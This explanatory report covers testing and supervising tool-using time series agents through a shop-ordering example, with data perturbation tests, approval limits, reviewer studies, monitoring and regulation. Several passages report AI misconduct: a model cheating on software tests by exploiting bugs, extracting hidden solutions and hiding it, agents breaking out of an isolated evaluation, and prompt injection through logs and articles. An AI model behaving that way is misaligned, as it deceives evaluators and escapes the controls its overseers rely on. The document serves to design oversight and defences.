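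No published test seems to change the data behind a tool-using time series agent and recalculate the right answers. Liu and colleagues report that TS-Agent's accuracy fell when they removed either its critic or its final check. This is evidence that both parts help, which the main results did not establish, but it doesn't show how much TS-Agent's answers depend on the series.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) comes closer, although it changes the agent's reasoning rather than its data. The method replaces one reasoning step with a thought that contradicts it, reruns the agent from there and compares the new answer with the old one. If the answer stays the same, the agent probably didn't rely on that step. A developer could do the same with a tool result, for example by returning four weekly totals of 820 and checking whether the agent still reports a jump.

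Changing the whole table takes little more work. For the question "When did the shop's sales jump?", four versions are enough to catch an agent that doesn't look:

| Version of the table | Weekly totals | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 820, 820, 960, 960 | Monday of week 3 |
| Jump moved | 820, 820, 820, 960 | Monday of week 4 |
| Jump removed | 820, 820, 820, 820 | They didn't |
| Table emptied | None | The data can't show it |

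An agent that always answers "week 3" gets one of the four right. The change has to reach everything the agent can consult, including charts, stored summaries and its memory of earlier runs, or the agent may find the old answer there. The developer should also run the original version twice. If 20% of the answers differ between two runs on identical data, a 25% difference after the change is weak evidence that the agent responded to it.

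### Keeping the answers out of reach

An agent that can run code can also search for the answers to its test. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard agent program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

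METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

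Discarding the attempts was not a neutral choice, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A developer should therefore decide how to score cheating before the test starts, and report how often it happened as a separate result.

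An agent can cheat on a time series test in several ways. The table may include dates after the forecast date, or the same folder may contain the program that generated the series, with the jump date in its settings. The data may also be public. Agents in *TimeSeriesGym* could use the internet. Kaggle keeps its test answers private, so Cai and colleagues made new splits, and the answers they held back presumably come from data that Kaggle has published. They checked whether GPT-4.1 remembered the challenges and found it about as familiar with them as with MLE-bench, another test built on Kaggle competitions. But the model could have memorized both, and the check didn't cover looking up answers during a run.

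It is safer to keep the answers and the grading program on a machine the agent can't reach, give the agent a copy of the data that ends at the forecast date, and block the internet unless the job requires it. If the agent does need internet access, the log should record every page and file it opens. The emptied table also helps detect leaked answers, because an agent that repeatedly names the right jump dates for series it has never received is getting them from somewhere else.

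## Supervising the agent in use

An agent that passes its tests will still make mistakes in use, so the shop's owner has to decide which actions it can take without asking and who checks the rest.

### Four levels of authority

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. An agent that could handle all the shop's ordering may still have permission only to suggest orders. For time series work, four levels are probably enough:

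| Level | What the agent may do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Query the sales table and answer questions | A new agent, or data unlike the test data |
| Recommend | Propose an order, which the owner places | Large or irreversible actions, with time to check them |
| Act within limits | Place ordinary orders and send unusual ones to the owner | Frequent actions with a small possible loss |
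| Act freely | Place any order that the ordering system accepts | Actions that are cheap to undo |

The choice depends on whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do and how much time there is. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on who authorizes it. If the supplier accepts cancellations until 6 p.m., the shop can undo an order at 5 p.m. but not at 7 p.m., even if the owner approved it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) lets a supervised agent act without explicit approval only if the action can be reversed or its harm reduced.

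Approval also takes time. If a power line will overload in 5 minutes and the operator usually takes 15 to respond, asking for permission has the same result as doing nothing. The operator could authorize the agent in advance to take a few reversible actions, such as discharging a battery, and leave everything else to the grid's ordinary protection equipment.

### A 10% rule for the shop's orders

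Suppose the ordering software accepts any weekly order within 10% of the previous week's and sends larger changes to the owner. If the previous order was for 960 items, the software accepts anything from 864 to 1,056, so an order for 1,000 goes through. If the previous order was for 820, the upper limit is 902, so the software sends an order for 960 to the owner.

That second order is the right one. Suppose the shop ordered 820 items for week 3, sold 960 by using up its spare stock, and now needs 960 for week 4. At $5 per lost sale, the cost of the rule depends on what happens to the held order:

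| What happens to the order for 960 | Items delivered | Cost of lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves it in time | 960 | $0 |
| The software reduces it to the limit | 902 | $290 |
| The software repeats last week's order | 820 | $700 |
| It waits and misses the delivery | 0 | $4,800 |

A developer who writes an approval rule therefore also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Reducing the order to the limit works well here, because the next week's limit is 992 and an order for 960 then passes. If an action can't be partly carried out, such as opening a switch, the default has to be to do it fully or not at all.

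The rule also misses some mistakes. After an order of 960, it blocks the straight-line order of 1,091, which would waste $117 in week 5, but allows the four-week average of 890, which would lose $420. A limit that reflected the shop's costs would allow smaller reductions than increases.

Widening the limit to 20% would let through the correct jump from 820 to 960, but also the order for 1,091. Narrowing it would produce more false alarms. If weekly demand varies randomly around 960 with a standard deviation of 40, and the agent orders whatever customers wanted the week before, the 10% rule will hold an order in about 9% of weeks, or five times a year. The shop also needs a fixed maximum, because an agent that raised its order by 10% every week would more than double it in eight weeks without breaking the rule.

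### Do people catch the mistakes?

An approval rule is useful only if the person reviewing the order can recognize a bad one. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, using data much like the shop's. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight flawed analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data. The language model Llama 3.1 70B had done the analyses, and the participants read a plain-language description of the methods and results. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

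The participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some of the serious ones. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored seasonality, an omission that takes knowledge of retail rather than statistics to spot. They were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions. An agent that leaves out the weekday comparison makes this second kind of mistake.

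In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided each analysis into clearly separated steps. One flaw was that the model had tested a single price instead of a range. Eight of nine reviewers caught it, compared with five of ten in the original format. When each step also included two alternative methods, four of nine caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. The groups are so small that these differences could be due to chance.

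*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 90 people who do some data analysis at work. Each person rated ten claims about visits to an online shop, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of the participants got only the claims, a third also got the code and its output, and a third got a panel showing the steps and results behind each claim.

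| Average rating | Claims only | With code | With steps and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Seeing code helped, but the average wrong claim still got a neutral rating. The panel seems to have worked far better, but it marked each wrong claim and the conflicting number in red. The experiment therefore shows that people believe a correct warning, not that they can find an error themselves. In use, the checking software will miss some errors, and a neat panel with no red in it might make those errors more convincing. Law and colleagues also measured people's opinions about accuracy, not their decisions.

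### How checking declines with routine

Reviewers in these experiments knew their job was to judge accuracy, but someone who approves an agent's actions every day has other work to do and sees mostly harmless requests. The best data on everyday approval come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

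Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to classify each command blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It missed only six that a person caught, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product with the automatic check, and the testers had no real project to protect, so the 13.6% may be lower than it would be in ordinary work. The 89% is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline within sessions, and figures from real use are consistent with it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, though plans may need more changes than commands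 do. Even so, it seems sensible to ask the owner about one weekly order rather than every query and calculation behind it.

The owner could measure the decline in a similar way, by having the software occasionally insert an obviously wrong order and cancel it if the owner approves it. If the owner approves most of these orders, the approval step is adding delay and very little safety.

### What a reviewer needs to see

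People checking an agent's work often want to see the data itself. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists using Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent, to analyze their own tissue images. All ten went back to images to check the agent's work, and eight had trouble following what it was doing while it ran. The agent produced 75 charts and other views across the sessions, none of them interactive. Four scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer they already knew. One got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

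Some of Virk and Liu's participants also asked for charts and concrete figures instead of statistical measures. For the held order of 960, the owner should see a chart of daily sales, with the raw table one click away, and a short message like: "The proposed order is 960, up from 820 last week. Sales each day last week were 20 higher than on the same day the week before. If you don't answer by 6 p.m., the order will be 902."

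The message should also include the baseline's order and any data problem, such as a missing day. The agent's explanation can come last, because reading a persuasive argument first may make the owner less likely to look at the chart.

### Does supervision cancel the benefit?

If the owner takes 15 minutes to work out an order by hand and 10 minutes to check the agent's order properly, the agent saves only 5 minutes. Passi and Singh (2026) recognize in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent loses much of its practical value if someone has to review every action. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats this as a general trade-off, in which more autonomy always comes with less frequent or weaker oversight.

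Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that supervising an agent doesn't require approving every action, but people need to be able to intervene when it matters. It reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Across Anthropic's wider customer base, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared to be irreversible, so it might be practical to require approval only for those.

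Users may interrupt an agent more often without catching more errors. An agent that runs without approvals gives its user more to interrupt, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified these reasons itself, and nearly half of the actions in the wider data were in software engineering. Passi and Singh add that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Users also need to know the agent's limits, see what it is doing and have real control over it. An agent that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise because people stop checking its work.

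The reply is convincing for the shop, where the 10% rule replaces 52 checks a year with about five. The value of each remaining check depends on how well the owner does it. If a share p of held orders is wrong, a wrong order costs L, and the owner catches a share d of the wrong orders, a check saves p × d × L on average. With p = 5%, L = $420 and d = 50%, a check saves $10.50. If d is only 13.6%, as in the coding study, a check saves $2.86, which is probably less than the owner's time is worth. For a power company that could black out a hospital, L is far larger, and the company should accept the delay.

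### Monitoring after deployment

Few agents will correct themselves when their performance declines. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that most systems either stay as they were at deployment or change only their stored memory. They also argue that an agent added to an existing anomaly detector should never do worse than the detector alone. The same standard makes sense for forecasts and orders, and checking it requires keeping the old method running for comparison.

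Each week, the shop's software can record the agent's order, the order the baseline would have placed, and the actual or estimated cost of each. If the two methods were equally good, the agent would do worse in at least 8 of 10 weeks only about 5% of the time, so it is reasonable to switch back to the baseline when that happens. Checking the latest ten weeks every week will cause more false alarms than that, but a false alarm only means the shop uses an equally good method for a while. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so a single very expensive week should trigger a review too.

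Other problems can be detected before the outcome is known. If the till starts to report sales in dozens, a weekly total of 960 becomes 80. The 10% rule would stop the resulting order, but the owner would get a strange proposal with no explanation. A better alarm compares each new total with recent ones and checks whether their ratio matches a change of unit, such as 12 for dozens or 1,000 for kilowatts and megawatts. It should also flag missing days, readings that stop changing and a daily pattern that shifts by an hour. These checks should run before the model reads the data and block automatic retraining on suspect values.

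| What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The agent did worse than the baseline in 8 of 10 weeks | Uses the baseline's orders until someone finds the cause |
| Sales fall to a twelfth, or days are missing | Repeats the last order based on good data and alerts the owner |
| The model or a tool has a new version | Lets the agent recommend but not order until it passes its tests again |
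| The model doesn't respond before the deadline | Uses the baseline's order |

The fallback must work without the language model or its provider, and the owner should test it before an emergency. The fallback won't help if the sales data are wrong, so the second row uses an older order instead of a new calculation.

A small update can change an agent's behavior. If a new version of the change-point tool counts days from 0 instead of 1, it will report the shop's jump a day early. Passi and Singh describe a computational biology lab that handles this by rerunning a fixed set of ordinary research tasks on new versions of agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The shop can do the same with its test questions if it controls when updates happen. The signed receipts Basu describes also let a reviewer reconstruct an old run and find which step changed.

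### Untrusted text and isolated code

An agent looking for the cause of a jump in the data may read news articles, system logs and descriptions of data columns. Its language model receives this text in the same sequence of tokens as the user's instructions, so an outsider who can write some of it may be able to change what the agent does. This is called *prompt injection*. Logs are an easily overlooked route for such attacks, but many record text that visitors typed into a website.

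Screening helps against such attacks. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 of them ten times each on several coding agents. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic check, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent. But with only 72 different attacks, the true success rate against the Claude models could still be as high as about 4%. The comparison was also already out of date when Anthropic published it, because OpenAI had since updated its check.

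Separating reading from acting is safer. A model without tools can read an article and pass the agent only a date, a place and a type of event from a fixed list, so the agent never sees the article. False information can still get through. An article about an invented street festival could raise Saturday's forecast without containing any instructions, so the shop should confirm events with a second source and keep its limit on orders.

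Code that an agent writes also needs limits, because a mistake or a successful injection could delete files or send data elsewhere. It can run in an isolated environment, or *sandbox*, with a copy of the sales table and a time limit but no passwords, internet connection or access to the ordering system. A separate program then checks each proposed order before sending it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, since each new capability needs its own configuration. An agent that only analyzes a table needs few capabilities, so its sandbox shouldn't take much work to maintain.

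A sandbox also needs testing. METR reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for operating road traffic and supplying electricity, so it could cover some agents that control traffic signals or grid equipment. The list doesn't include ordering stock or trading shares.

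Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article imposes a general duty to approve every action.

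These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

Trading agents already face specific rules. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls and trading limits, and to test and monitor their systems. Under the more detailed Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must block orders that exceed its limits on price, value or volume before they reach the market, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule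 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors.

The EU regulation also requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before any substantial update. Replacing the language model inside a trading agent would probably count as a substantial update, even if the firm's own code stayed the same.
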